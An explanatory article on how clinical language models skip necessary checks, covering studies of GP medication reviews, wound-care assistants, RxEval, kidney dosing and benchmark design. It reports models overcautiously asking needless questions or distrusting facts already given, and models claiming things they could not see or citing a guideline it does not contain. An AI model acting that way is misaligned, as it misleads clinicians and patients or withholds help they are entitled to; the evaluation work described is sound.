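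In other cases the record was out of date or had never contained the fact:

- A 32-year-old woman was taking the combined contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The system recommended stopping the pill immediately. It should first have asked whether she was still pregnant.
- A 76-year-old woman with heart failure took verapamil, which can make heart failure worse. The system recommended stopping it at once without finding out why she took it, which was probably to control her heart rate. The clinician rated this as the only failure of the 178 that could have caused severe harm.
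- A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription on record, and the system recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes can't live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital clinic whose prescriptions do not appear in the GP record.

The insulin case shows why a missing entry needs careful interpretation. The system treated the lack of a prescription as proof that the patient had no insulin. If a doctor had followed the advice and prescribed a second supply, she could have taken too much.

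Premature action accounts for just under a quarter of the 178 failures. Normand and colleagues classed another 12 patients under unsafe sequences of treatment, but for them too the first step should have been to gather information. For example, the system advised starting the anticoagulant apixaban without an assessment of the patient's bleeding risk. Together the two groups make up about 30% of the failures. The clinician judged that 92% of all failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice. But medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, where there is often time to correct a mistake.

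With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower overall than with medium effort (0.435 compared with 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1). Those scores cover failures of every kind, but the result is unsurprising for missing facts, since a model can't work out from a GP record what a hospital clinic prescribed.

The study's design also encouraged premature action. The model had one attempt at each patient and could not ask questions or look anything up. It was instructed to act decisively, and a referral to a specialist counted as an answer only if it stated what needed to happen. The researchers wrote the instructions this way so that the model would not simply tell everyone to seek medical advice. Because the model had to give an answer, the 42 cases don't show how often it would have assumed a fact if it could have asked.

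The system also received only coded data, without free-text notes or complete hospital records, so it lacked facts that a GP with the full record might have found quickly. A single expert reviewed every case while looking at the system's output, which may have made the expert more likely to agree with it. Normand and colleagues estimated that this bias raised agreement on whether a patient had a problem by at least 7.9 percentage points, which suggests the system's true performance was somewhat worse than the headline figures.

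### Facts that only the patient can see

A better record would have prevented some of those failures, but some facts never enter any record. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 patients having surgery for skin cancer. While waiting for a surgeon to close the wound, the patients practised wound care on a mock wound, following 14 steps such as washing their hands, applying Vaseline and taping on a dressing. They wore a smartwatch and could ask a voice assistant for help, but a researcher was choosing or writing the assistant's replies.

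The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed an answer. For 67 of these (41.9%), knowing the procedure was not enough, because the answer depended on what the patient was holding, what the wound or dressing looked like, or what the patient had already done. One patient asked, "Is this the tape?" The assistant had the information that the step required tape, but it had no view of the object.

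Bali and colleagues then gave the questions to seven language models, first with only the conversation so far, then with the full 14-step procedure added, and finally with a four-page handout on wound care as well. The average share of answers with an error fell from 68% to 63% and then to 55%. Even with all the information, the best model made an error in 39% of its answers.

Adding the procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to introduce a later step before the patient had finished the current one. The researchers found 35 answers that began doing this once the procedure was added and 7 that stopped. For example, when a patient at the hand-washing step asked "Do I do it?", GPT-4o at first told the patient to wash thoroughly. With the full procedure, it added that the next step was to put the bag of supplies on the clean counter, although it had no information about whether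 the patient's hands were clean.

Developers often respond to unsafe advice by adding guidelines to a model's input. A guideline can identify a necessary fact, which is the first step of a check, but it can't supply that fact. In this study, adding guidelines even made some models more likely to proceed as though an earlier step were complete.

The researchers told six models not to infer anything about the patient that the conversation had not established, and not to move on before the current step was complete. If a fact was unavailable, the models were to give a description or a criterion, or ask a clarifying question. These instructions helped, but the average error rate was still 47.5%. When a patient held up a packet and asked whether it was Vaseline, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no camera, said that it appeared to be.

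The 47.5% includes errors of every kind, such as wrong medical advice, so it does not measure how often the models assumed unseen facts. In the earlier test with all the information, premature steps and unfounded claims about what the patient could see together made up roughly a third of errors. The 47.5% is also an average over all three levels of information, and three of the six models were newer than those in the first test, so it can't be compared directly with the 55%. A language model, GPT-4o, did most of the grading. Human graders agreed with it reasonably well on whether an answer contained an error, but they did not validate how it sorted errors into types. The result does show that an instruction not to assume can reduce errors but does not reliably prevent them.

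### Fasting before anaesthesia and blood tests

The record is incomplete on fasting, and only the patient knows whether they have eaten. People eat at home, nobody writes it down, and the answer changes with the next meal. The record may show that a nurse gave the patient fasting instructions, but that doesn't show the patient followed them.

Fasting before a general anaesthetic reduces the risk that food or acid from the stomach will enter the lungs, because the anaesthetic suppresses the reflexes that normally keep them out. The usual rule for healthy adults is no food for at least six hours and no clear fluids, such as water or black coffee, for at least two. Suppose a man has toast at 7 a.m. and his hernia operation is at 2 p.m., so he will have fasted for seven hours, which is enough. If the hospital moves the operation to noon, he will have fasted for only five, and a check he passed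 that morning no longer holds even though he has eaten nothing since.

The wording of the question matters too. A patient who has had only a milky coffee may honestly answer yes to "Have you fasted?", although many hospitals treat milk as food. It is safer to ask what the patient last ate or drank, and when. The answer includes a time, so staff can recheck it if the schedule changes.

In an emergency there may be no time to wait, or the patient may be unconscious. Anaesthetists then treat the stomach as full and use a technique that protects the airway quickly. This is also an assumption, but a sound one, because the precautions usually do little harm if the stomach is empty. The enoxaparin dose has no equally safe default, since too much can cause bleeding and too little can leave the clot untreated.

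Advice to fast also has preconditions. Someone who takes insulin and stops eating can develop dangerously low blood sugar unless a clinician adjusts the dose. A chatbot that tells every patient to eat nothing after midnight, without asking about diabetes medicines, has skipped a necessary check even if the fasting time is correct.

For blood tests, fasting mainly affects what the result means. A glucose of 130 mg/dL after an overnight fast is above the diabetes threshold of 126, and a doctor would normally repeat the test to confirm the result. The same reading an hour after breakfast is unremarkable. If the record contains only the number, a model that treats it as a fasting result may suggest diabetes in a healthy person, and one that treats it as a result after a meal may miss the disease. The model can prompt for the missing information, although a patient may not remember whether they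 ate before a test three weeks ago. It can also explain what the result would mean in each case. Often the best solution is a test that doesn't depend on fasting, such as HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. That test has preconditions too, since some kinds of anaemia and a recent blood transfusion can distort it.

Anaesthetists need to know whether a patient's stomach is empty, and even an accurate fasting time is only a proxy for that. It is less reliable in patients who take GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), which treat diabetes and obesity partly by slowing the passage of food out of the stomach. These patients may follow the fasting rule exactly and still have food in their stomachs.

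A system that checks fasting therefore also has to check whether the patient takes a GLP-1 drug. The hospital record may not include this either, because many people buy the drugs privately. The dose, how recently treatment began, and symptoms such as nausea or bloating also help clinicians judge the risk. Skipping the latest dose doesn't rule out the risk, since weekly semaglutide stays in the body for several weeks. If doubt remains, an anaesthetist can examine the stomach with ultrasound or take the same precautions as for a full stomach. Official advice on whether to stop these drugs before an operation has changed in recent years, so a model may have been trained on an outdated rule.

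None of the studies described here was designed to test fasting advice. The wound-care study is probably the closest, because only the patient could supply the missing fact. Its results give some reason to worry that a model with the full surgical checklist would move on to the next item before establishing when the patient last ate.

### When questions become a burden

A system that asks about every missing fact would be tiresome and possibly unsafe. Too many questions could cause the same fatigue as too many alerts, and people might then answer carelessly or go back to a system that asks no questions.

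Yang and Wu's results suggest that this is a real problem. When Qwen had all the available evidence about a patient, it still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Yang and Wu also tested Qwen when it could only give a diagnosis or abstain. Adding the options to ask for more evidence and to defer prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made in that setting, but it also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. New correct diagnoses in other cases made up for less than half of that loss, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

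Too much caution can also lead a model to ignore information it already has. One patient in the wound-care study had just cleaned the counter and asked how the assistant knew it was clean. GPT-4o replied that it did not know and told the patient to wipe the counter down. Bali and colleagues found such errors rare, but patients would quickly lose trust in an assistant that made them.

These drawbacks are a reason to avoid indiscriminate questions, but not to skip checking. The experts who wrote model answers for the wound-care study had no more information than the language models, and they asked a clarifying question in only 4 of 171 cases. In 36 cases, they described the object so that the patient could identify it, for example by explaining that the Vaseline was in a labelled packet. In another 5, they gave a criterion the patient could apply, such as that the dressing should completely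 cover the wound. These answers assumed nothing about what the patient could see and did not prolong the conversation.

This kind of help shifts work to the patient. Someone with poor eyesight may not be able to read a label, and an anxious patient may not trust her own judgement of a dressing. Bali and colleagues therefore suggest basing the response on what the assistant and the particular patient can each establish. If neither can settle the matter, the assistant should admit this and refer the patient to someone who can.

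The comparison used for emergency tests also applies to questions, except that asking tries the user's patience as well as causing delay. Asking for a creatinine result is clearly worthwhile before giving a 78-year-old woman a treatment dose of enoxaparin, but not before recommending a simple moisturiser for dry skin, because no plausible result would change that recommendation.

Some developers are building this selection into their systems. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a program that works on a user's question before it reaches the language model. The program uses a structured map of medical knowledge to list the explanations that fit what the user has written and identify which missing facts would distinguish between them. It stops asking when it has resolved the relevant context or the map offers no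 further informative question. If the evidence is still insufficient, the program is meant to avoid an answer more specific than the facts allow. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that also chooses follow-up questions for each case, but for diagnosis. Both systems depend on choosing questions well, a task on which Qwen did little better than chance.

Access to the record would remove many questions. For the woman with the leg clot, a system could look up her creatinine, platelet count and recorded allergies, and ask about them only if an entry was missing, old or unclear. It would still need to know whether she was bleeding and whether anyone planned a spinal procedure, because both can change within hours. It could ask the doctor both questions in one message before recommending a dose.

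## When the fact is recorded but overlooked or misinterpreted

A language model can have every fact it needs and still recommend the wrong treatment. It may overlook a recorded allergy, or it may misinterpret a fact, for example by treating a creatinine of 1.3 as nearly normal in a small woman of 78. In the study of NHS patients, failures to apply knowledge to the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one, so more medical knowledge would not have prevented most of the mistakes.

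### A benchmark built from skipped steps

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 language models choose drugs for real hospital patients. Its 1,547 questions cover 584 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. Each question concerns one moment in a hospital stay when a doctor made a new prescribing decision.

The model receives a profile with the patient's age, sex, medical history, allergies and home medicines, followed by a timeline of laboratory results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. It then has to choose from a list of drugs, each with a dose and a route. The right answers are the drugs the patient's own doctors ordered at that moment, and there may be several. Every question also has five wrong options.

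The benchmark is useful for studying skipped checks because of how the researchers made the wrong options. For each drug the doctors had ordered, a language model wrote out the likely reasoning step by step, and another model checked the steps against the record. A model then removed or altered part of the reasoning and chose the drug that would follow from the changed version.

In one example, a scan showed pneumonia, so the patient needed an antibiotic. A penicillin allergy ruled out the usual choices, and end-stage kidney disease affected the dose. The doctors ordered levofloxacin. Amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common pneumonia treatment that contains a penicillin, became a wrong option. A prescriber who skipped the allergy check might order it.

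The researchers discarded options that anyone could reject without knowing the patient. Nitrofurantoin, for instance, doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient. A physician reviewed 95 of the remaining wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

Any mistake the doctors made still counts as a right answer in the answer key. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series wrote the reasoning and the wrong options, which could have helped or hindered the three models from that series that took the test.

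### Results for 16 models

An exact match means the model chose all the right drugs and no others. The table gives results for eight of the 16 models and for random guessing.

| Model | Exact match | Share of chosen drugs that were right | Share of right drugs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% |
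| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1% | 67.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 16.7% | 55.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% |
| Random guessing | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 had the best exact-match score, 48.7%. The abstract gives the best as 46.1%, which is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that came first on F1 (a measure that combines the last two columns).

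Exact match alone is a poor guide to skipped checks, because a model fails if it leaves out a single useful drug. GPT-5 scored 69.2% when there was one right answer and 6.0% when there were seven or more. The share of chosen drugs that were right is more informative, because each wrong option would make sense only if some step in the reasoning were missing or different. On average, about a fifth of the drugs GPT-5 chose were wrong, as were about a third of those Gemini 3 Flash chose.

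Lack of medical knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. GPT-4o did poorly in the study, yet it and the other seven proprietary models tested all score above 89% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Extra training on medical text also made little difference. The three medical models in the study scored at most 2.2 points higher on F1 than the general models they were built from.

Long records may be part of the problem. Timelines averaged about 8 events for questions from early in a hospital stay and about 31 for questions from late in the stay. Six of the eight proprietary models had their lowest F1 on the late questions. From early to late, F1 fell by 6.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not fall for GPT-5. Patients who have been in hospital longer may also have more complicated illnesses, so the length of the record might not explain the whole difference.

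The models made some use of the patient's profile, which contains allergies and home medicines. When Chen and colleagues removed it, GPT-5-Mini's exact-match score fell from 42.7% to 33.2%.

### Oversight errors and reasoning errors

Chen and colleagues also looked at individual failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call a failure an oversight error when the model doesn't use a fact plainly in the record, and a reasoning error when it doesn't draw a necessary conclusion from the facts.

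| Type of error | Model | Drug chosen | Fact in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | GPT-5.4 | Enoxaparin | Heparin allergy |
| Oversight | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Concentrated dextrose (sugar) | Blood glucose already raised, at 151 mg/dL |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 | Intravenous magnesium sulfate | Creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL |
| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intravenous labetalol, which lowers blood pressure | High blood pressure caused by alcohol withdrawal |

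The magnesium error is a typical reasoning error. The kidneys remove magnesium, so a patient with poor kidney function can accumulate a dangerous amount. A doctor could recognise the danger without an entry in the record that read "poor kidney function", but the model had to infer the poor function from the creatinine.

The two types are not as distinct as they appear in the table. Chen and colleagues write that avoiding the oversight errors takes no reasoning, but a model must connect enoxaparin with heparin to reject it for someone with a heparin allergy. Allergy software makes the same connection when it matches drugs by class. The models had to answer with letters only, so their answers don't show whether GPT-5.4 overlooked the allergy or failed to apply it to enoxaparin. It could also have overlooked the creatinine altogether when it chose magnesium.

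Overlooked and misinterpreted facts need different remedies. A developer can make an overlooked allergy more prominent, but making a creatinine of 2.3 more prominent won't help a model that misinterprets it. It would be better to give that model the conclusion, such as "severe kidney impairment". These examples show that both errors still occur in strong models, but not how often.

### Repeating the allergy list

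Chen and colleagues investigated why models choose drugs the patient is allergic to. They collected the 70 questions on which Gemini 3 Flash had made this error and the 67 on which Gemini 2.5 Flash had. They then asked the same questions again with the patient's allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt.

Gemini 3 Flash stopped choosing drugs on the allergy list in 59 of the 70 cases where it had done so, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58 of 67. Together they corrected 117 of 137 errors (85.4%). A case counted as corrected even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

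The repeated list contained no new information about the patient or the drugs, so the models must have had enough medical knowledge to avoid most of these errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models failed to attend to the allergy field, which appeared earlier in a long prompt. A language model uses attention to weigh different parts of its input as it produces each word, and a fact that receives little weight has little effect on the answer.

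The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Repeating the list moves the allergies closer to the answer, but it also hints that they matter for this question. A general reminder to check for allergies might have worked as well, which would suggest that the models had the fact available but did not apply the rule. The paper describes no comparison with such a reminder, or with a second run of the same questions unchanged. Some errors might have disappeared on a second run anyway, because the researchers selected only cases in which the model had already failed.

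The test also covered only two models, both from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line. It did not include GPT-5.4, whose enoxaparin error is the paper's main example, so it can't show whether a repeated list would have corrected that error. The test did not measure possible side effects, such as whether a prominent allergy list leads a model to reject safe drugs.

Repeating important facts is still a precaution that a hospital could easily adopt, but it is not enough by itself. In 20 cases, the model chose a drug on the allergy list immediately after reading the list a second time. Ordinary allergy software would be a sensible additional check.

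### Age and existing medicines

Models also overlook facts other than allergies. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to read a hospital patient's record up to a certain point and recommend what to do next. They report that a public hospital has used it for more than six months to draft parts of patients' notes.

Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors graded the model's answers for 101 patients against a list of criteria for each case, and wrote 387 comments explaining their grades. Of these, 66 concerned the patient's age, and the model had met the criterion in only 3% of them. In one case, a surgeon complained that the model should have explicitly considered that the patient was 91. In another, the model gave a 91-year-old patient's age as 45.

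Another 27 comments concerned medicines the patient was already taking or interactions between drugs. The model had met the criterion in about 15% of these. One reviewer noted that it had left out the patient's aspirin and clopidogrel, which both reduce clotting, and listed different medicines instead. For the woman with the leg clot, the same omission could hide a serious risk, because taking either drug with enoxaparin makes bleeding more likely.

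These figures count comments, not failure rates. Reviewers tend to comment when something is wrong, and one family doctor wrote 275 of the 387 comments. Some of the age errors may also have a different cause. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the real patients were women in their seventies. This looks more like confusion with an invented patient than overlooking the recorded age.

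The findings concern one small model, so they don't show that larger models make the same errors as often. The model repeatedly neglected two facts that doctors consider basic, even though it averaged 84.9% on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.

### Calculating kidney function from creatinine

An error about a patient's age can also make other facts misleading, because age affects what a creatinine result means. The formula behind kidney-dose alerts is the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976:

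creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for a woman

Creatinine comes from muscle, which explains the other terms. Older people, lighter people and women usually have less muscle, so they produce less creatinine. If they have the same blood level of creatinine as a muscular young man, their kidneys must be removing it more slowly.

That is why the woman with the leg clot has a clearance of only about 28, although her creatinine is just slightly raised. A man of 30 who weighs 90 kg and has the same creatinine has a clearance of about 106. If a model misread the woman's age as 45, it would calculate a clearance of about 43 and leave her on the full dose, even if its arithmetic were correct.

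The formula gives only an estimate. It is based on data from 249 patients, nearly all of them men, and its factor of 0.85 for women is an approximation. It can overestimate clearance in someone who is very overweight, because fat adds weight but produces no creatinine, and in a frail patient whose creatinine is low because she has lost muscle.

More than one answer can be right even when the clearance is correct. Chen and colleagues describe heparin, but not enoxaparin, as safe in severe kidney impairment, whereas the US label allows enoxaparin at the reduced dose. So a model that recommended ordinary heparin for this woman may have checked her kidney function properly.

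### Why eGFR can give a different dose

Laboratories usually report the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, along with the creatinine. The common equations for eGFR use creatinine, age and sex but not weight, and they adjust the result to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres.

This adjustment makes it easier to compare patients and classify kidney disease, but it can mislead someone choosing a dose for a very small or very large patient. The equation that many American laboratories have adopted since 2021 gives this woman an eGFR of about 42. If she is 155 cm tall, her body surface area is about 1.47 square metres, and removing the adjustment lowers her eGFR to about 36. Both numbers are above 30, but her creatinine clearance is 28.

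A model that compares the eGFR from the laboratory report with the enoxaparin threshold would therefore leave her on the full dose. The mistake is easy to miss because the two estimates have similar names and units. Her eGFR may be closer to her true kidney function, but the dosing threshold on the label refers to creatinine clearance. For some other drugs, including metformin, the usual threshold is an eGFR. A system has to establish which measure applies to each drug before comparing the values.

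### When creatinine is changing

Both estimates assume that creatinine is stable, with the kidneys removing it as fast as the body produces it. When the kidneys suddenly fail, creatinine builds up in the blood over several days. Until it levels off, they overstate how well the kidneys are working.

One of the invented patients in *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) is a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. Her creatinine was 1.5 yesterday and is 3.0 today, and she has passed no urine for 24 hours. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a clearance of 54 for yesterday and 27 for today, but because she is producing no urine, her real clearance is probably close to zero.

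The woman with the leg clot could have the same problem. If her creatinine was 0.8 yesterday and 1.3 today, her real clearance would be below 28 and perhaps below 15, the level under which the European Medicines Agency does not recommend enoxaparin for treating a clot. During recovery, the formula instead underestimates kidney function, because creatinine takes time to fall.

A program that uses only the latest creatinine result can't detect either situation. It needs at least two results with their dates and times, and ideally the patient's urine output. If creatinine is changing quickly, the safest response is to report that the estimate is unreliable and refer the dosing decision to a pharmacist or kidney specialist.

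### Antibiotic doses in acute kidney injury

Hambrick and colleagues tested six free chatbots on the cases of the 25-year-old patient and two children. The children, aged 11 and 2, were receiving continuous kidney replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock. The researchers asked for a dose of the antibiotic cefepime for the 25-year-old and the 11-year-old, and a dose of meropenem for the 2-year-old. Six investigators entered all three cases into every chatbot between July and September 2025. Each investigator also entered the cases into one chatbot three times to see whether the answers changed.

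The investigators first reviewed the research and agreed on suitable doses. They then compared the chatbots' answers with those doses and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. The last column shows how much the daily dose varied, as a percentage of the lowest dose, when one person repeated the same question.

| Chatbot | Agreement with the experts' consensus | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose |
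|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Google Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

ChatGPT's figure of 469% means that, for the same patient and question, its highest dose was on average nearly six times its lowest. Claude's figure excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine. A patient without working kidneys clears cefepime slowly, and too much of it can damage the nervous system.

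Equations in an answer were not a reliable sign of a correct dose, though a hurried doctor could easily mistake them for a careful check. ChatGPT used equations about how the body handles drugs in 15 of 18 answers. OpenEvidence, which is designed for clinicians and cited real medical sources every time, never used them and agreed with the experts most often. In one answer about the 2-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, Claude did several calculations correctly but recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, less than half the amount in the consensus. It also converted that dose to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct figure.

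Statements of uncertainty weren't much more helpful. Claude included them in all 18 answers and Copilot in only one, but the two models agreed with the experts equally often.

The questions were difficult, the evidence on them is limited, and the two reference standards sometimes disagreed. The study had only three cases and used free chatbot versions from the summer of 2025, so the scores are little evidence of how the best current models would perform. The variation between repeated answers is harder to excuse, because expert disagreement doesn't explain why the same chatbot would give very different doses for the same patient.

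### Contradictory answers about metformin

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, studied the difference between having a medical rule available and applying it. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Metformin is contraindicated in patients with kidney impairment this severe because it raises their risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

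The researchers gave models this description along with a claim that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The models had to decide whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. One response chose "contradiction" and correctly explained the danger. Another response to the same prompt chose "neutral", explaining that metformin treats blood sugar but isn't known to protect the kidneys, and did not mention the contraindication.

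The researchers also asked directly whether it was true that the patient's kidney function made this dose contraindicated. The response they quote correctly answered "true" and explained the risk.

The full study had four types of reasoning task, with ten questions each. Six models (o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B) answered every question ten times. Average accuracy was 4% on the type of task that included the metformin case. When the researchers asked directly about the same medical rules, every model except Llama scored at least 96%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but lack a reliable way to combine it with the facts of a case.

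The 4% score probably exaggerates the problem. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, so a score near zero suggests that the models were consistently answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. In the metformin case, for example, the drug may still lower the woman's blood sugar even though it is unsafe for her, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to a question about expected benefits.

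The direct questions were also much easier. They stated the drug, the threshold and the danger, and the model only had to judge whether the statement was correct, without having to apply the rule unprompted. Models usually rejected false versions of the same statements, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

Even so, a doctor who asks whether metformin is safe for this patient will probably get a warning, while one who asks what benefits to expect may get an accurate answer that never mentions the patient's kidneys, although the question included her eGFR. Similarly, in the allergy experiment, the models usually avoided the dangerous drug once the prompt drew attention to the relevant fact.

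### Telling an overlooked fact from a different judgement

A model can reach an unexpected conclusion without overlooking anything. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, tested whether models could identify missing treatments for chronic kidney disease. They wrote 100 synthetic cases with complete laboratory results and medicine lists. The patient lacked at least one recommended drug in 75 cases, and the other 25 had no omissions. Four models reviewed each case three times, for a total of 1,200 calls.

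The drugs belonged to three groups. All four models found at least 97% of the omissions in each of two groups: SGLT2 inhibitors, which protect the kidneys and heart, and finerenone, which also protects the kidneys. The prompt stated the thresholds for both, so these scores mainly show that the models could apply a rule they had just been given.

The third group was renin-angiotensin inhibitors, blood pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys but can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The researchers deliberately counted these drugs as missing even in 20 patients with an eGFR below 15, nine of whom were on dialysis, to see how models behave where guidelines give no answer. The main international guideline, from the organisation KDIGO, recommends starting the drugs only at higher levels of kidney function.

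| Model | Recommended the drug, patients not on dialysis | Recommended the drug, patients on dialysis | Omissions found outside these 20 cases | Same findings in all three runs | Cases with a factual drug error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 100% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 11 | 1 of 9 | 98.8% | 81% | 2% |
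| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 96.5% | 60% | 18% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each missed 18 of the 20 omissions under the researchers' rule. Yeh and colleagues read all 48 answers in which any model had failed to recommend the drug, and every answer gave a reason. The score alone would have suggested that the models had overlooked it. GPT-5.4 withheld the drug only from patients on dialysis, because slowing kidney disease was no longer the goal. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld it from most of the other patients, citing high potassium, sudden kidney injury or a drop in blood pressure. The researchers regard these as different policies and warn that a low score on their rule does not mean a model is less safe.

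The models almost never overlooked a treatment in the other cases, which contrasts with the errors in RxEval. One likely reason is that Yeh and colleagues gave the models a short, structured summary of each patient and stated most of the rules. Chen and colleagues gave them much longer records, some with more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and left them to work out which facts mattered. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the length of the record.

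DeepSeek reported the same omissions in all three repeated runs for only 60% of cases, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable. A few of the 117 corrections in the allergy experiment could therefore have come from ordinary variation between runs.

A single nephrologist set the answers for the 100 cases, and the researchers examined the models' reasons only after seeing the results. Those reasons could be incomplete, since a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Some were also wrong. In two cases with patients on dialysis, DeepSeek's explanations included the claim that KDIGO advises doctors to stop or avoid renin-angiotensin inhibitors when dialysis begins. The guideline doesn't recommend this, but a doctor who didn't look it up could have mistaken the claim for a completed check.

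## How tests detect and score a skipped check

A model can give the right answer without making a check, so testers need other evidence that it made one. They can change one fact about a patient, such as kidney function, and see whether the recommended dose changes. They can also look for the check in the model's questions and requests.

Ordinary exam questions provide neither kind of evidence, since each comes in a single version that supplies every fact the model needs. Question writers also tend to leave out irrelevant results, so a creatinine result in the question is a hint that kidney function matters. Exams have also become too easy to distinguish between good models. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, ran eight models on eight candidate benchmarks and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores were too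 close to the maximum.

Testers have developed four main alternatives, which detect different failures.

| Design | What the tester does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired cases | Changes one fact and keeps the rest | A recorded fact that has no effect on the answer | Failure to look for a fact that nobody supplied |
| Fact removed | Takes out a fact that the decision needs | Assuming the fact instead of asking for it | Failure to use the fact when it is there |
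| Physicians' rubric | Lists in advance what a good answer must contain | A missing question, test or warning, even when the final advice is right | Anything the physicians left off the list |
| Harm grading | Has experts rate how much harm each error could do | Which omissions matter most | The reason for an omission |

### A paired case and its scoring

The case of the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot can serve as a small test. In one version, her creatinine is 0.9, her clearance is about 41, and the right dose is 50 mg every 12 hours. In another, her creatinine is 1.3, her clearance is about 28, and the right dose is 50 mg once a day. A third version omits the creatinine, so the model should request it, look it up, or give a dose for each level of kidney function. The table shows how five imaginary systems would perform.

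| System | Creatinine 0.9 | Creatinine 1.3 | No creatinine | Both doses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the full dose | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Always gives the reduced dose | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No |
| Always asks for the creatinine, even when it has it | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No |
| Uses the creatinine if it has one, otherwise assumes it is normal | Right | Right | Wrong | Yes |
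| Uses the creatinine if it has one, otherwise asks | Right | Right | Right | Yes |

If the tester scored the first two versions separately, a system that always gave the full dose would score 50%. Giving credit only when both doses are right would reduce its score to zero, because it ignores creatinine and gives the same dose twice. A system that picked one of the two doses at random would still get both right a quarter of the time, so a test needs many pairs.

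The size of the change also affects what a test can show. With creatinine values of 0.9 and 2.0, a model only has to detect that one result is clearly abnormal. Values of 1.2 and 1.3 fall on either side of the threshold, and a model can only tell them apart by doing the calculation. A model that gets the easy pair right and the hard pair wrong has probably detected the result but misinterpreted it. One that fails both may have missed the creatinine or may lack the rule.

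### Cases with a fact removed

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, qualified its advice or asked a question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing.

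Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 replies. One passed 52% of them and the other 70%, so they disagreed about what counts as enough caution. The same four models, acting as graders, passed between 66% and 84%.

Deleting half a message is also a crude way to remove a fact. Afrasyab reviewed the 33 different prompts behind the graded replies and judged that 14 were still answerable. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where uncertainty would have been out of place. In addition, 24 of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which made it obvious that something was missing. A better method is to remove one specific fact, such as the creatinine, and have a clinician confirm that the remaining facts aren't enough to determine the dose.

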